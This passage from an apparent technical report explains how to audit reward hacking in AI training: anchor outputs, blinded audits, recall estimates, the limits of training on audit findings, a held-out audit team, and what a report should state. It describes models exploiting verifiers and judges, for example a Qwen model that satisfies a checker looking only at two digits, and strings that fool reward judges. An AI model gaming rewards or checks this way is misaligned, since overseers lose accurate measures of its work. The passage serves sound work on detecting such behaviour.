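The team also needs a set of anchor outputs, which are older answers with settled verdicts that appear in every audit. If auditors found 60% of the exploits in the anchors last time and find 45% now, the auditors have probably changed. If their recall on the anchors is steady but their recall on the new model's planted flaws is lower, the new model's exploits are probably harder to find. Auditors will eventually recognize the anchors, so the team should replace a few each time while keeping enough old ones to compare one audit with the next.

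Auditors should read both models' answers in a single shuffled batch, without knowing which model wrote each answer. If they read the old model's answers in March and the new model's in June, a change in how they label answers would look like a change in the model.

A team that is unsure of recall should report a range. If recall on the stronger model's exploits could be anywhere from 30% to 80%, a confirmed rate of 6% means a true rate between 7.5% and 20%. Reporting the recall at which the models' ranking changes also helps. The weaker model's rate is 10%, so the stronger model has the higher rate if auditors find less than 60% of its exploits.

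Small audits can rarely show which of two models has the higher exploit rate, even when recall is estimated separately for each. With 200 audited answers and 50 planted flaws per model, the 5-point difference between the estimates of 10% and 15% would have a 95% margin of error of about 11 points. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take nearly five times as many answers and planted flaws.

### Using the findings in training

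Once a team has found exploits, it can penalize them. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) showed how well this can work. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check supplies the reward. A small Qwen model had to replace digits in a sequence, but the verifier checked only the last two. Each prompt included a hint that got those two right and the earlier digits wrong. After ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

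Moya and colleagues then repeated the training with audits that revealed whether an accepted answer was correct. The method estimates which changes to the model would make accepted errors less likely, weighting each error found by the inverse of its chance of being audited. It also removes any part of the correction that would affect how fast the acceptance rate rises, so that correct answers replace the accepted errors. Accuracy reached 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when they audited a random quarter of them.

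They also proved that the verifier's verdicts alone can't guarantee such a result, because the training record looks the same whether or not some accepted answers are wrong. However, their audits were always right, whereas in an ordinary audit, an exploit that auditors overlook would count as a correct answer and keep its full reward. The guarantee also doesn't cover answers that have no chance of being audited, and a correction that works at one stage can weaken or reverse as the policy changes.

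For example, suppose the developer's top slice contains 100 exploits: 40 judge-targeted tricks, 30 invented citations and 30 answers that meet the rubric's wording but not its intent. Auditors find 85% of the tricks, 60% of the citations and 27% of the wording-only answers, or 60 exploits in all. Training on these findings removes 90% of the tricks, half of the invented citations and none of the wording-only answers. The same auditors now find about 20 of the 49 remaining exploits. Their findings have fallen by two-thirds, but exploits have fallen by only half. Their recall has dropped from 60% to 42%, even though they still detect each kind of exploit at the same rate. If wording-only answers also became more common, the number of findings could keep falling while the true exploit rate rose.

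Improving the judge has similar limits. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers retrained judges on strings known to fool them. The average number of false positives during policy training fell from 655 to 42, and the retraining prevented all eight collapses that false positives had caused. Yet another search found new strings that fooled the retrained judges between 8.75% and 31% of the time. Known exploits may also persist. In Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic tests, a correct checker had to replace the faulty one every second step to prevent collapse, and even then the policy kept writing the word that triggered the fault.

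### A held-out audit team

When audit findings are used to change the reward, the policy is partly trained to satisfy the auditors, which makes their later audits less trustworthy. A second team should therefore run separate audits and never share its findings with the people who train the policy or revise the judge. This team should have its own auditors, planted flaws and list of tricks.

Separating the teams is not enough if both miss the same exploits. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the tricks that fooled the reasoning judges also fooled the stronger model that those judges imitated. The held-out team should therefore rely mainly on checks against outside evidence, such as opening every source.

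A second team is expensive. At the prices used earlier, a mixed team of models and doctors costs about $7,200 per audit, or $86,400 a year for monthly audits. Having held-out doctors read 200 top-scored answers in full every quarter adds $48,000 a year. The held-out team also creates a safety risk, because it may know about exploits that the developer has not fixed. It should disclose any that could seriously hurt someone, then stop using them to measure progress.

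Even the held-out rate can be misleading if the developer uses it to choose between versions. The lowest of ten estimated rates will tend to be too low, because choosing the lowest favors estimates that fell below the true rate by chance. Auditing the chosen version again on fresh answers avoids this.

Keeping the planted flaws secret also makes the result harder for outsiders to check. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, discusses the same problem with private test questions. Publishing the questions allows scrutiny but shortens their useful life. The survey suggests combining stable anchors with fresh, blinded items, dated releases and periodic human checks. An audit team could publish its planted flaws after retiring them.

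### What a report should state

A reader can compare an exploit rate with another only if the report gives:

- the unit counted (answers, prompts or training runs), the population and the cutoff;
- the versions of the policy, the judge, its prompt and the auditors;
- how many outputs the team audited, flagged and confirmed, and how it chose them;
- the rule for deciding that something is an exploit;
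- recall and the false-alarm rate for each model, with intervals, and recall for each kind of exploit;
- whether anyone has used these auditors' earlier findings to train the policy or change the judge.

Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring the judge's error rates on a policy's own outputs at both the start and the end of training. Ulurmak and Kurban would also record whether the model could inspect the tests or scoring code, how many independent runs there were, and whether the behaviour continued after someone closed the loophole.

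The number of findings from an open-ended search measures neither their rate nor their variety. *PROBE* (2026) trained small models to find cases where AI agents broke any of 20 rules. One version produced the most hits, 1,914 per 100 test episodes, but they covered only 55% of the rules.

Ulurmak and Kurban also warn against pooling different kinds of reward hacking into one rate. They distinguish exploiting a learned reward, gaming visible tests, tampering with the system that runs the tests, and neglecting qualities that nobody measures. The warning also applies to an audit of a single judge. Suppose 8% of one model's answers contain empty self-praise and 2% cite an invented trial, and the figures for a second model are 1% and 6%. If no answer contains both, the pooled rates are 10% and 7%, so the second model looks safer even though it cites invented trials three times as often.
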